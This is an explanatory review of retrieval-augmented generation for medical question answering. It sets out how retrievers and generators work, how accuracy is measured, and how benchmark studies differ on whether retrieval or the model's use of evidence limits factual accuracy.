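# Retrieval-augmented generation in biomedicine: does the retriever or the generator limit factual accuracy?

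## How retrieval-augmented answering works and what can limit its accuracy

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search supplies a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, with passages related to a question before the model answers it. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the method in 2020 for tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. The part of the system called the retriever searches a collection of documents, the corpus, and ranks passages for the question. The language model, called the generator, receives the top-ranked passages along with the question and writes the answer. The answer can be wrong because the retriever missed the passage containing the needed fact, or because the generator received that passage but failed to use it.

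Medical researchers disagree about whether poor retrieval or models' poor use of the retrieved evidence reduces accuracy more. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had medical experts trace evidence from search to answer on 200 questions and concluded that retrieval was the first bottleneck. Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, ran five models with and without retrieval on ten sets of questions and concluded that the main bottleneck was the models' weak use of what the search finds. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the word "bottleneck", which can mean several different quantities.

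### Why medicine adopted it

A language model's knowledge stops at its training text, while clinical guidelines and drug information keep changing. Kim and colleagues cite an evaluation in which models struggled with questions about newly approved drugs. Models also produce fluent but false statements (hallucinations) and references that nobody can trace. With RAG, a hospital can add a new guideline to the corpus without retraining the model, and a reader can open the cited passage and check the claim. Regulatory guidance on clinical decision support stresses that clinicians should be able to review the basis for certain recommendations themselves. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024), who introduced the MIRAGE benchmark in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, suggest that medicine may do better to use language models for reasoning and get the facts from another source.

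These reasons apply to some questions more than others. The answer to whether poison ivy is contagious, for example, has not changed since any current model was trained. Retrieval is most needed for questions about recent guidelines, a hospital's own protocols and a patient's own records, but Kim and colleagues point out that these rarely appear in the benchmarks researchers use. A benchmark can therefore show no gain from RAG even when RAG is useful for a question about last month's guideline.

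### One question through the pipeline

Kim and colleagues put questions, such as whether poison ivy is contagious, to a conventional RAG system, which runs a single search with the original question and passes all the top-ranked passages to the generator. Their corpus combined 23.9 million articles from PubMed, the US database of biomedical abstracts, with 29.9 million passages from Wikipedia. It also included about 301,000 passages from the clinical reference StatPearls, about 126,000 from 18 medical textbooks, and 723,000 from the guidelines of nine organisations.

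Long documents have to be cut into passages before they can be searched this way, and the rules for cutting them differ between studies. Xiong and colleagues treated each StatPearls paragraph as a passage, with its headings attached as a title, and cut textbooks into pieces of at most 1,000 characters. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used pieces of up to 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and overlapped neighbouring pieces by 50 tokens, so that a sentence on the boundary would appear whole in at least one of them.

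In *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency*, Stepanyan and McDermott (2026) had a language model compare pairs of retrieved passages and pick the more helpful one. Passage length made almost no difference on average across all types of query, but exam-style questions did best with passages of 128 tokens, while scientific queries kept improving up to 2,048. The choice of corpus mattered more than passage length or the type of search index. The judge preferred passages from a combined corpus in more than 63% of comparisons with each single-source corpus. The study measured how useful the passages were, not how accurate the answers were, so it bears only on the retriever.

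The retriever then scores the passages against the question and keeps the best k. There is no agreed value of k. Nourbakhsh and colleagues kept 5 passages, Bal and Puhan kept 10, Kim and colleagues kept 16 in their expert study, and Xiong and colleagues kept 32. A larger k is more likely to include the needed passage, but it also brings in more unhelpful ones.

Software pastes the chosen passages into the prompt, the text that the generator receives, together with the question and some instructions. These instructions vary. Xiong and colleagues asked the model to use the documents, reason step by step and give a definite answer. Bal and Puhan told theirs to rely only on the documents, cite them by number, and say so if the evidence was insufficient. When the search fails, a model following Xiong and colleagues' instructions can still answer from what it learned in training, while one following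 Bal and Puhan's declines every such question, including those it would have answered correctly without the documents.

The system then outputs an answer with citations. For the poison ivy question, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy. Llama-3.1-8B, a small openly available model from Meta, used some of that material in its answer. The retriever picked the wrong passages, but a competent generator would have ignored them, so the error is hard to attribute to either component alone.

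### How a retriever ranks passages

The oldest method still in wide use counts words. BM25 (short for "Best Match 25") gives a passage a score for each question word it contains and adds the scores up. A word scores more if it is rare in the corpus and if it occurs often in the passage, and less if the passage is long. In the form that *Latent Terms* (2026) sets out, the score of passage D for question Q is

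score(Q, D) = Σ IDF(t) · f(t, D) · (k₁ + 1) / ( f(t, D) + k₁ · (1 − b + b · len(D) / avglen) )

The sum runs over the words t of the question. f(t, D) is the number of times t occurs in the passage, len(D) is the passage's length, and avglen is the average length in the corpus. IDF, or inverse document frequency, is the weight for rarity. A common version, which *Off the Beaten Path* (2016) uses, is

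IDF(t) = ln( 1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5) )

where N is the number of passages in the corpus and n the number that contain t. In a corpus of a million passages, a word found in 100 of them gets a weight of 9.2, and a word found in half of them gets 0.69. So "ivy" counts for far more than "is".

The constant k₁ controls how quickly each further occurrence of a word adds less to a passage's score. With k₁ = 1.2 and a passage of average length, one occurrence multiplies the word's weight by 1, two by about 1.4, and ten by about 2, with an upper limit of 2.2. The constant b, between 0 and 1, sets how much the formula penalizes long passages. *Off the Beaten Path* sets b to 0.75; Nourbakhsh and colleagues used lower values, k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, and gave words in titles double weight. The method is fast because it uses an inverted index, which *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) describes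 as a table that lists the passages containing each word.

BM25 is good at matching exact names, such as drugs, genes and anatomical terms, which matter in medicine. However, it does not match synonyms. A passage headed "Toxicodendron dermatitis" is about the poison ivy rash, but it scores zero if it shares no words with the question.

Dense retrieval tries to get around this by comparing meanings. A neural network called an encoder turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on related matters get similar vectors. The best-known biomedical example is MedCPT, which Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023) built from 255 million pairs of a query and an article that a searcher had clicked on, drawn from PubMed search logs from 2020 to 2022. MedCPT has one encoder for queries and another for articles. It scores the relevance of article d to query q as the inner product of their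 vectors, E(q)·E(d), which is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries.

Training works by contrast. The researchers feed in a batch of pairs and adjust the encoders to make this quantity small for each query:

−log( exp(E(q)·E(d)) / Σ exp(E(q)·E(dₘ)) )

Here d is the clicked article, and the sum runs over all the articles in the batch, including d. The quantity shrinks as d's score rises above the others'. A matching term does the same from the article's side, and pairs with more clicks get more weight. After training, a computer can encode the whole corpus once and store the vectors. For each new question, it then only has to encode the question and search for the nearest vectors.

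A click is a rather weak sign of relevance because it shows only that an article looked promising to somebody, not that it contained the answer. The vectors also blur important distinctions. Jin and colleagues report that a search for the gene MAP3K3 also returns articles that mention only MAP3K7, and nobody can tell from the scores why this happens.

MedCPT's advantage over BM25 is also smaller than its reputation suggests. On five biomedical search tasks, its two encoders averaged 0.443, against 0.454 for plain BM25. They scored higher than BM25 on three of the tasks but much lower on BioASQ, a set of expert questions about the PubMed literature. MedCPT's average exceeded BM25's, reaching 0.510, only when it also used its re-ranker, a slower network that processes the query and each top article together and reorders the list. Xiong and colleagues and Nourbakhsh and colleagues both used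 the encoders without the re-ranker, so it would not be surprising if MedCPT did no better than BM25 in RAG systems like theirs.

Word counts and vectors fail on different questions, so many systems run both and merge the lists. Their scores are on unrelated scales, so adding them makes little sense. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, proposed merging the lists by rank alone. A passage at rank r in a list earns 1/(k + r), and its final score is the sum over the lists. Here k is a constant, which they set to 60, and is unrelated to the number of passages kept. The constant reduces the differences between top ranks, so that a high rank in one list cannot decide the outcome alone. With k = 60, a passage that comes 61st in both lists scores 0.0165, slightly more than the 0.0164 for a passage that comes first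 in one list and is missing from the other. Xiong and colleagues used this method to fuse BM25 with MedCPT.

### What counts as an accurate answer

Studies of medical RAG report at least three different things under the heading of accuracy, and RAG can raise one while lowering another.

Multiple-choice accuracy is the share of exam questions on which the model picks the right option. Most large comparisons use it because it is objective and easy to score. However, a model that guesses among four options will get about a quarter of the questions right, and a model can also pick the right option after faulty reasoning. Xiong and colleagues withheld the answer options from the retriever because a real patient's question comes without any.

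Factuality is whether an answer's statements are true. Kim and colleagues split each answer into single statements and had residents and clinical fellows judge them. They reported the share of statements that were true and the share of answers with no false statements. The second measure is much stricter. If an answer makes ten statements and each has an independent 97% chance of being true, the whole answer has only a 74% chance of being free of errors. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote that 400 mg was the safest single dose of ibuprofen. It cited a study that used that dose, but the study examined how the body processes the drug, not which dose was safe.

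Completeness is the extent to which an answer includes its must-have statements, the individual facts that experts consider necessary for an adequate answer. For poison ivy, these might include that the rash does not spread from person to person and that plant oil left on clothes can still cause it. (These examples are illustrative and not from the study's list.) A fully covered statement earns 1 point and a partly covered one earns 0.5. An answer consisting of one true sentence would have perfect factuality but poor completeness. Omissions are also harder for readers to spot than false claims, since nothing on the page looks wrong.

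Two automatic measures are used in place of these, and both can mislead. Nourbakhsh and colleagues scored open-ended questions with ROUGE-L, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words loses points. One of the measures in Bal and Puhan is faithfulness, which is agreement with the supplied passages, so an answer can score well by agreeing with a wrong passage. When they supplied no passages, faithfulness was 0.978 out of 1, higher than for any of their retrieval strategies, because the answers had nothing to contradict.

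### When retrieval helps and when it hurts

The fair comparison for any RAG system is its no-retrieval baseline, which is the same model answering the same questions without any passages. Simple algebra shows what determines the difference in accuracy between the two.

Sort the questions by what the search brings back. For a share s of them, the passages together contain what a correct answer needs. Call this sufficient evidence. On those questions, let u be the number of percentage points of accuracy that the model gains over its baseline. On the remaining share, 1 − s, the passages fall short, and some of them may lead the model astray. Let d be the number of points it loses there. Then

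net effect of RAG = s·u − (1 − s)·d

RAG has no net effect on accuracy when the two terms are equal, which happens at s = d/(u + d). The table shows two invented cases. Both models use the same retriever, which finds sufficient evidence for 40% of questions.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions with sufficient evidence (s) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Points gained on those questions (u) | 25 | 3 |
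| Points lost on the rest (d) | 5 | 6 |
| Net effect of RAG, in points | +7 | −2.4 |
| Value of s at which RAG breaks even | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Net effect with perfect retrieval (s = 1) | +25 | +3 |

The weak model gains 10 points of overall accuracy from questions where the search finds the evidence and loses 3 from questions where it does not, for a net gain of 7. The strong model gains 1.2 and loses 3.6, for a net loss of 2.4. Both models use the same search, yet a team testing the weak model would report that RAG works, while a team testing the strong one would report that it does harm. RAG would improve the strong model's accuracy only if the retriever succeeded on more than two thirds of questions, and even a flawless retriever would add only 3 points.

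A strong model's u is small because it has little left to gain. If it already answers 92% of the well-supplied questions correctly, u cannot exceed 8. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found across nine models that the gain from an improved form of RAG generally narrowed as accuracy without retrieval rose. But *PubMed Reasoner* (2026) reports the opposite order for a system that builds reasoning into the search. Of the three sizes of Qwen2.5 tested with it, the largest, with 72 billion parameters, gained the most. A larger model starts with more knowledge, but it may also search and read better, which would raise both s and u.

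The formula is only an accounting identity, and a change in one term can affect another. Supplying more passages raises s but also adds more useless ones, which may lower u. A search can also succeed only in part, for example by finding three of the five facts an answer needs. Finally, the questions for which a better retriever newly finds evidence may differ from those the old one could already handle. If they are more obscure, the model probably knows less about them, and u would be higher for those questions than the old average suggests.

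### Three meanings of "the retriever is the limit"

The claim that the retriever limits accuracy may mean that retrieval causes the loss against the baseline. In the invented example, this is true of the strong model but not of the weak one, which has no loss. Even for the strong model, the loss depends on both the retriever and the generator, because it is the product (1 − s)·d. The first factor is how often the retriever fails to find the evidence. The second is largely due to the generator, which, when given useless passages, gets questions wrong that it had answered correctly without them. If d were zero, RAG could never do worse than the baseline, however bad the search.

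Alternatively, the claim may be about which component offers more room for improvement. Replacing the present retriever with a perfect one adds (1 − s)·(u + d) points. That is 18 for the weak model and 5.4 for the strong one, of which 2.4 only restores the baseline. The retriever is the limit in this sense if that gain is larger than the gain from a perfect generator, one that answers correctly whenever the evidence is present and ignores useless passages. If the weak model's unaided accuracy is 50% both where retrieval succeeds and where it fails, a perfect generator would have u = 50 and d = 0. That would add 13 points, fewer than the 18 from perfect retrieval. If the retriever succeeded on 80% of questions instead of 40%, perfect retrieval would add 6 points and a perfect generator 21, so the generator would be the limit even though the model is the same. The two gains are equal at s =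 0.5.

The claim can also mean that swapping one available retriever for another changes accuracy more than swapping one model for another. Nourbakhsh and colleagues found the reverse, with the choice of model mattering much more than the choice of retriever or corpus. This result is important for anyone deciding where to spend money, but it does not settle how much a better retriever could add. If the four available retrievers find sufficient evidence for between 38% and 42% of questions, replacing the worst with the best raises the weak model's accuracy by 1.2 points, while a perfect retriever would still add more than 17 points. Models also differ greatly in how accurately they answer without any search, so swapping them can change accuracy by a wide margin for reasons unrelated to how they use evidence.

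The two main studies are therefore less directly opposed than their wording suggests. Kim and colleagues name the choice of which passages to cite as the second bottleneck after retrieval, so by "first" they may mean the earlier step in the pipeline as much as the larger bottleneck. Nourbakhsh and colleagues base much of their case on swaps, but they also report experiments on how models handle good evidence, and on that point the two studies do disagree.

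Three kinds of experiment can tell these meanings apart. One is to swap a single component and hold everything else fixed. Nourbakhsh and colleagues crossed five models with four retrievers and four corpora. Bal and Puhan kept one generator, GPT-4o-mini, and varied only the retrieval strategy; plain vector search came within 0.005 of the best strategy on a combined 0-to-1 score. Swapping directly answers the question about products, and adding a no-retrieval condition shows whether retrieval lowers accuracy. Swapping cannot show how well a retriever better than those tested would perform.

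To measure u, researchers supply sufficient evidence themselves, which sets s to 1 and leaves the generator as the only source of error. *BioHarness* (2026) does this with the evidence included in some benchmarks and treats the result as an upper bound on what retrieval could give. However, few benchmarks include such evidence, and only two of the eight in that study do. Nourbakhsh and colleagues instead selected 100 questions for which a language model rated the evidence from each retriever as sufficient. This measures u on questions where retrieval is easy, and u might be different where retrieval is hard.

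The remaining experiment is to add irrelevant passages, which contain none of the information the answer needs, and measure how far accuracy falls. Nourbakhsh and colleagues mixed 20 unrelated documents into the retrieved results. This kind of test shows how much of u remains when good evidence is mixed with irrelevant text. To measure d, an experimenter has to leave out the good evidence, supply only the kind of passages a failed search returns, and compare the answers with the no-retrieval baseline.

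## Benchmark scores with and without retrieval

In the first large comparison of medical question answering with and without retrieval, Xiong and colleagues tested 41 combinations of corpus, retriever and model on MIRAGE, a benchmark they assembled from 7,663 multiple-choice questions. All six models had a higher average score with retrieval, by between 1% and 18%. The 18% is a relative gain for GPT-3.5, whose average accuracy rose from 60.69% to 71.57%, or 10.9 percentage points. The models are old (the GPT-4 version dates from June 2023), but the breakdown of the averages helps to explain what later studies found.

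### What the MIRAGE average hid

MIRAGE combines five question sets. Three contain exam questions: MedQA-US draws on the US medical licensing exam, MedMCQA on Indian medical entrance exams, and MMLU-Med on the medical subjects of a general knowledge test. The other two concern the research literature. PubMedQA has "yes", "no" or "maybe" questions about the findings of published studies, and the BioASQ set has yes/no questions written by experts. Xiong and colleagues removed the abstracts that normally accompany the PubMedQA questions, so the retriever had to find them. In the comparison below, the models received 32 passages from a combined corpus in the retrieval condition and reasoned step by step in both conditions.

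| Question set | Questions | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with retrieval | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med | 1,089 | 89.44 | 87.24 | 72.91 | 75.48 |
| MedQA-US | 1,273 | 83.97 | 82.80 | 65.04 | 66.61 |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 69.88 | 66.65 | 55.25 | 58.04 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 39.60 | 70.60 | 36.00 | 67.40 |
| BioASQ | 618 | 84.30 | 92.56 | 74.27 | 90.29 |
| Average of the five sets | | 73.44 | 79.97 | 60.69 | 71.57 |
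| Average over all questions | 7,663 | 74.2 | 74.6 | 59.7 | 65.2 |

With retrieval, GPT-4 did worse on all three exam sets. Only the drop on MedMCQA is clearly larger than chance would produce. The 1.2-point drop on MedQA is about the size of the standard error on either score. GPT-4's average still rose by 6.5 points, and 6.2 of those came from PubMedQA.

Xiong and colleagues gave each set equal weight, so the 500 PubMedQA questions counted as much as the 4,183 from MedMCQA. The last row of the table, calculated from the rows above it, counts every question once. On that count GPT-4 gained 0.4 points, because it answered about 206 more literature questions correctly but 174 fewer exam questions. GPT-3.5's gain halves to 5.5 points. Neither weighting is more correct than the other. A tool for checking published findings should do about as well as in the PubMedQA row, while a tool for clinical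 vignettes might do slightly worse than the model alone.

Retrieval raises PubMedQA scores so much because the benchmark's questions come from PubMed abstracts, which are in the corpus. Without the abstracts, GPT-4 scored barely above random guessing among three options. The retriever ranked the right abstract first for 79.6% of the questions, and the model then mostly had to read the conclusion from it. This is good evidence that RAG can supply a fact the model lacks, but the search is unusually easy because each question comes from the abstract the retriever has to find.

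Retrieval could raise or lower accuracy, depending on the corpus. GPT-3.5 answered 74.3% of BioASQ questions correctly without retrieval, 88.5% with passages from PubMed, and 59.7% with passages from StatPearls, a clinical reference that says little about individual research findings. Accuracy was between 57.8% and 61.2% for all six retriever set-ups that Xiong and colleagues tried on StatPearls, and about as low with textbooks. These runs almost directly measure d, the number of points a model loses when the search fails. If StatPearls contains almost none of the answers, s is near zero and the whole drop of 13 to 17 points is d.

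On exam questions, the choice of corpus made little difference. GPT-3.5 scored 55.3% on MedMCQA without retrieval and between 52.7% and 55.6% with any single corpus and any retriever. Only the combined corpus noticeably improved its score.

The best number of passages also depended on the questions. Retrieving eight or fewer tended to lower GPT-3.5's exam scores, but beyond that the scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of passages, up to 32. On PubMedQA, one passage was enough for high accuracy, and adding more reduced it. Some of the weaker models could not have processed all the text they were given. At the corpus's average passage length, 32 passages contain about 7,000 tokens, but Llama 2 and the medical model Meditron accept at most 4,096, and PMC-LLaMA, another medical model, accepts only 2,048. Retrieval raised their scores by an average of 3.1, 3.1 and 0.5 points,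 respectively.

Xiong and colleagues also used MIRAGE to test whether GPT-3.5 makes least use of information in the middle of a long prompt, an effect that other researchers had found in language models and called "lost in the middle". They sorted the PubMedQA and BioASQ questions by where the passage with the answer fell in the prompt. Accuracy was higher when the passage was near the beginning or the end. The lower accuracy in the middle would be a failure of the generator, because the retriever had already supplied the evidence.

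The evidence for it is rather thin, however. A passage's position depended on how the retriever ranked it, so the questions with badly placed passages may have been harder. On PubMedQA, at most 102 of the 500 questions had the right abstract in a position other than first, and those were the only data for all the remaining positions. A better test would change only the passage's position within the same prompt.

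### Exam losses in five open models

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested whether MIRAGE's gains carry over to models that an organisation can run on its own hardware. They evaluated five models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, on three exam sets and seven question sets with free-text answers. Two of their four corpora were professional sources (16.2 million PubMed abstracts and a set of textbooks), and two were lay sources (Yahoo Answers and HealthCareMagic, a collection of patients' questions with doctors' replies). They describe the effect of retrieval as small and inconsistent, typically within 1 to 2 points.

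On the free-text questions, the largest average gain in ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, was 1.18 points, when Llama-3.1-8B received PubMed abstracts. On six of the seven question sets, most changes were below one point, and many were negative. The exception was BioASQ, where PubMed abstracts raised the scores of all five models by 2.3 to 7.1 points. As in MIRAGE, the clearest gain came where the corpus was known to hold the answers, although this BioASQ set has only 80 questions.

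ROUGE-L scores are weak evidence that retrieval made no difference to accuracy. Average scores ranged from 12.8 to 14.7 out of 100 across all models and corpora. But ROUGE-L cannot distinguish a true sentence from a false one that uses nearly the same words, so a retriever could correct a dangerous error and barely change the score.

On the exams, where scoring is objective, the losses were often larger than 2 points.

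| Model | Exam average, no retrieval | Exam average with retrieval, lowest to highest corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 77.3 to 80.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 79.7 to 81.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 75.7 | 68.6 to 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.4 | 82.3 to 86.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6 | 84.0 to 84.9 |

Of the 20 pairings of model and corpus behind this table, 18 scored below the no-retrieval baseline, and 12 differed from it by more than 2 points. The table may overstate retrieval's performance, since its figures appear to use the best retriever for each exam. In the breakdown by retriever, 79 of the 80 combinations of model, corpus and retriever scored below the same model without retrieval, and the exception scored 0.1 points above it. The exam results show fairly consistent losses, so "small and inconsistent improvements" describes them too favorably.

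These tables only partly support Nourbakhsh and colleagues' conclusion that the model matters far more than the retriever or corpus. On the free-text questions, the five models' average scores without retrieval span 1.3 points, while changing the corpus shifts Llama-3.1-8B's score by 1.4. On the exams, the models span 10.7 points, but much of that is due to Mistral-7B. The other four are within 3.6 points of one another, while changing the corpus shifts Llama-3.1-70B's score by 4.6.

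The exam baselines look high. Without retrieval, the three small models scored between 72.6% and 80.8% on MedMCQA, whereas GPT-4 scored 69.9% on MIRAGE's larger sample of questions from the same source. Some individual results are also hard to explain. On MedQA, Qwen2.5-72B scored 81.9%, below the 83.7% of the 7-billion-parameter version. Llama-3.1-70B scored 91.7% on the same US licensing questions when retrieving from Yahoo Answers and 81.1% when retrieving from medical textbooks.

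In a side experiment on a subset of the test questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 72.8% with five passages that BM25 retrieved from PubMed. The same set-up scored 79.3% on the full exam sets. This 6.5-point gap is another reason for caution, because it is larger than most of the retrieval effects the paper reports.

If the scoring was too lenient both with and without retrieval, the measured difference may still be about right, but if it was too lenient only when the prompt contained no passages, some of the apparent loss with retrieval is an artefact. The models may also have seen the questions in training, since all three exam sets had been public for years. Retrieval would then have little to add, however well the models could use evidence.

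The number of passages may also account for part of the loss. Nourbakhsh and colleagues supplied five, which is in the range where retrieval lowered GPT-3.5's exam scores in MIRAGE. When they tested other numbers, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B did best with 25 or more, but Mistral-7B's accuracy fell steadily beyond three passages and reached 51.2% at 25.

The main tables therefore show that conventional RAG helps these models little on these questions and often lowers their exam scores, but they do not show why. Nourbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that the experiments do not directly measure how models use evidence, and they base their argument that the generator is the bottleneck more on separate tests with sufficient evidence and added noise. They also left out proprietary frontier models, which they accept may use retrieved passages better.

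### Questions from patients and clinicians

Exam questions poorly represent what most people ask. *Does Domain-Specific Retrieval Augmented Generation Help LLMs Answer Consumer Health Questions?* (Fensore, Carrillo-Larco and colleagues, 2025) tested four open models on consumer questions from the US National Institute of Diabetes and Digestive and Kidney Diseases. The models consistently did better without retrieval, both on automatic measures of similarity to a reference answer and on qualitative assessments. RAG was competitive only in certain areas, such as agreement with scientific consensus and avoidance of harm, which may matter most to patients.

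Fensore and colleagues point to weak retrieval. Precision at 5, the share of the top five passages that were relevant, was 0.15, or an average of 0.75 relevant passages per question. This figure alone doesn't show whether the retriever was to blame, because that depends on how many relevant passages the corpus contains for each question. If there is only one, the highest possible score is 0.20, and 0.15 would mean that the retriever found it for three quarters of the questions. If there are five or more, the retriever did badly.

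In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) wrote or adapted 63 open-ended questions on HIV care, ranging from basic facts to complex patient cases. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and the medical model MedGemma-27B with and without retrieved excerpts from US, European and World Health Organization guidelines. GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 5 against an expert-validated reference answer. At first, both models scored slightly lower for comprehension, reasoning and knowledge with retrieval, but later results partly favoured it.

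Many answers included a remark that the excerpts lacked the needed information. One question was which cells HIV mainly infects, which a treatment guideline is unlikely to explain. The answer described what was in the excerpts instead of naming the cells, and the grader marked it as a misunderstanding of the question. The prompt instructed the models to say if the excerpts were insufficient and then answer from their own judgement, but sometimes they gave no answer. Both the corpus and the generator are partly at fault, since a model without any excerpts would have answered the question.

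Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues then removed the questions to which the models had responded that the guidelines lacked the answer. On the remaining questions, retrieval improved Llama-3.1-8B's scores on exam-style questions and complex cases but still lowered them on basic facts. MedGemma-27B improved only on exam-style questions and did worse on the other two kinds.

This step has a selection problem because it relies on the models' responses rather than on a check of the guidelines. A response that the information is missing may be correct, but it may also occur because the retriever missed the relevant section or the generator failed to use a passage it had been given. Excluding these failures makes RAG look better than it is.

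Suppose the guidelines answer ten questions and the search finds the right passage for six. If the model correctly responds that its excerpts do not answer the other four, the filter removes those four, and the retriever appears never to have failed. To prevent this, a clinician would have to mark which questions the guidelines cover before any model answers them. The samples are also small. The exam-style questions were the only group in which both models improved, and there were only ten of them before filtering.

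The filtered result can still help evaluate a different system, in which software detects when the model's output describes the excerpts as insufficient and asks the question again without them. The filtered scores estimate what retrieval contributes on the questions where that system keeps the excerpts. Even that system would have scored lower than the model without retrieval on the basic questions.

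### Studies that report gains

*MRAG* (Li and Zhu, 2026) reports the broadest favourable result since MIRAGE. Its benchmark has 13 datasets in English and Chinese, including MIRAGE's five question sets. Retrieving eight passages from PubMed and Wikipedia raised the average score on those five sets for all eight models tested, by 3.2 to 10.8 points. GPT-4o rose from 80.2% to 85.2%. As in MIRAGE, most of GPT-4o's gain came from PubMedQA, which contributed 4.2 of the 5 points. Retrieval slightly lowered the MMLU-Med scores of six of the eight models.

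On MedQA, by contrast, retrieval raised the scores of five of the eight models, including GPT-4o (from 86.5% to 89.3%) and GPT-3.5 (from 61.5% to 67.3%). The GPT-4o result shows that retrieval can help a strong model on a licensing exam. Li and Zhu also found that larger versions of Qwen2.5 gained slightly more from retrieval than smaller ones, which they attribute to the larger models' better use of the documents.

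Some of their data should be treated with caution, however. Qwen2.5-72B scored 43.9% on MedMCQA without retrieval, while Nourbakhsh and colleagues report 82.5% for the same model on questions from the same source. Sampling differences can't plausibly explain a 39-point gap, so the prompts or the scoring must differ greatly. The 82.5% looks high, but the 43.9% also looks low, since it puts Qwen2.5-72B well behind the older GPT-3.5. If a problem such as badly formatted answers lowered the score without retrieval, and adding passages happened to fix it, the measured gain from retrieval would be exaggerated.

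Li and Zhu report 20 scores for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA on the five shared sets. Fifteen of these are within 0.1 points of the scores from Xiong and colleagues, who used a different retriever, different prompts and four times as many passages. Such close agreement is surprising given these differences, so Li and Zhu's scores for the two models probably add no independent evidence.

For long answers, Li and Zhu had GPT-4 compare pairs of responses and converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Retrieval raised GPT-4o's rating for usefulness from 932 to 1,271 and lowered its rating for readability from 1,180 to 1,082. The paper's text also reports an improvement in medical knowledge, but its table shows a fall from 1,062 to 696. One of the two must be wrong, so the knowledge ratings are unreliable.

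*MedBioRAG* (Kim, 2025, a different Kim from the lead author of the expert study) describes a system that combines retrieval with fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. Retrieval alone raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 81.8% to 86.9% on MedQA and from 44.7% to 66.7% on PubMedQA. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on similar questions, without retrieval, improved PubMedQA accuracy more, to 80.7%, and adding retrieval to the fine-tuned model raised it to 85.0%.

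The same system lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 88.2% to 66.9% on BioASQ and from 51.5% to 45.4% on MedQA. Kim attributes the accuracy lost when too many documents are retrieved to noise and conflicting information. A weaker model may be less able to handle both.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the study's gains. First, the percentages are consistent with test sets of only about 100 to 140 questions each, so GPT-4o's improvement on MedQA would amount to about five questions. Second, the prompt asked for a single letter and left no room for reasoning. With this prompt, GPT-4 scored 66.7% on MedQA without retrieval and 78.8% with it. In MIRAGE, where it could reason step by step, GPT-4 scored 84.0% without retrieval. Part of the gain from retrieval may therefore have only made up for the lack of step-by-step reasoning.

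*Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* (Moëll, Farestam and Beskow, 2025) reports the largest exam gain. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on 488 questions from the Swedish doctors' exam rose from 52.2% to 65.6% when it was given extra medical texts. The researchers warn against reading much into this because they made the benchmark, so they knew what kinds of questions it contained and could choose texts to suit them. They think the experiment shows that added context can help answer specific questions, but not that RAG improves medical understanding or makes a model safe for clinics.

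The Swedish baseline may also be too low. Moëll and colleagues counted any malformed answer as wrong, including one that gave the correct option but left out its letter. Formatting errors could explain why Gemini 2.5 Flash scored below Gemma 2, a much smaller and older model from the same company, which got 61.3%. If the added texts also changed how the model formatted its answers, the 13.4 points would overstate the gain in knowledge.

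Studies of single clinical topics have found both gains and losses from retrieval. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two such studies in a review of earlier work. Wada and colleagues tested a locally run model on questions about contrast media, the substances that make organs visible on scans. The model hallucinated in some scenarios without retrieval and in none with it. Rewthamrongsris and colleagues asked three proprietary models about antibiotics to prevent infective endocarditis, an infection of the heart's lining. Retrieval lowered the accuracy of two models and left the third's about the same. Both topics are narrow and have published guidance, so these conditions do not guarantee a gain from retrieval.

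Yuan and colleagues' experiment shows how retrieval can score well without making a system more useful. They retrieved labelled case descriptions to help models infer where in the brain a seizure began. As a check, they also tried a method with no language model that copied the label of the most similar case. It scored 55.7 on a 0-to-100 accuracy measure. The score fell to 50.4 when they kept cases with identical text together, so that the method could no longer retrieve a test case's duplicate, and to 49.0 when they kept cases from the same publication together. Any benchmark whose corpus contains the source of its questions, as PubMed does for PubMedQA, carries a milder form of this risk.

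### What separates gains from losses

The type of question accounts for most of the difference. The table shows the results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the three studies that tested them on the same question sets.

| Question set | GPT-4, Xiong and colleagues | GPT-4o, Li and Zhu | GPT-4o, Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med | 89.4 → 87.2 | 93.1 → 92.5 | not tested |
| MedQA | 84.0 → 82.8 | 86.5 → 89.3 | 81.8 → 86.9 |
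| MedMCQA | 69.9 → 66.7 | 76.2 → 75.8 | not tested |
| PubMedQA | 39.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 78.3 | 44.7 → 66.7 |
| BioASQ | 84.3 → 92.6 | 88.1 → 90.5 | 96.1 → 97.1 |

With retrieval, PubMedQA scores rose by more than 20 points every time, despite different retrievers and prompts. Scores on the exam sets changed by between −3 and +5 points. The answer to a PubMedQA question depends on one finding in one abstract, which a model is unlikely to have memorised. An exam vignette tests common knowledge and the ability to apply it to a patient, and there may be no passage that states the answer.

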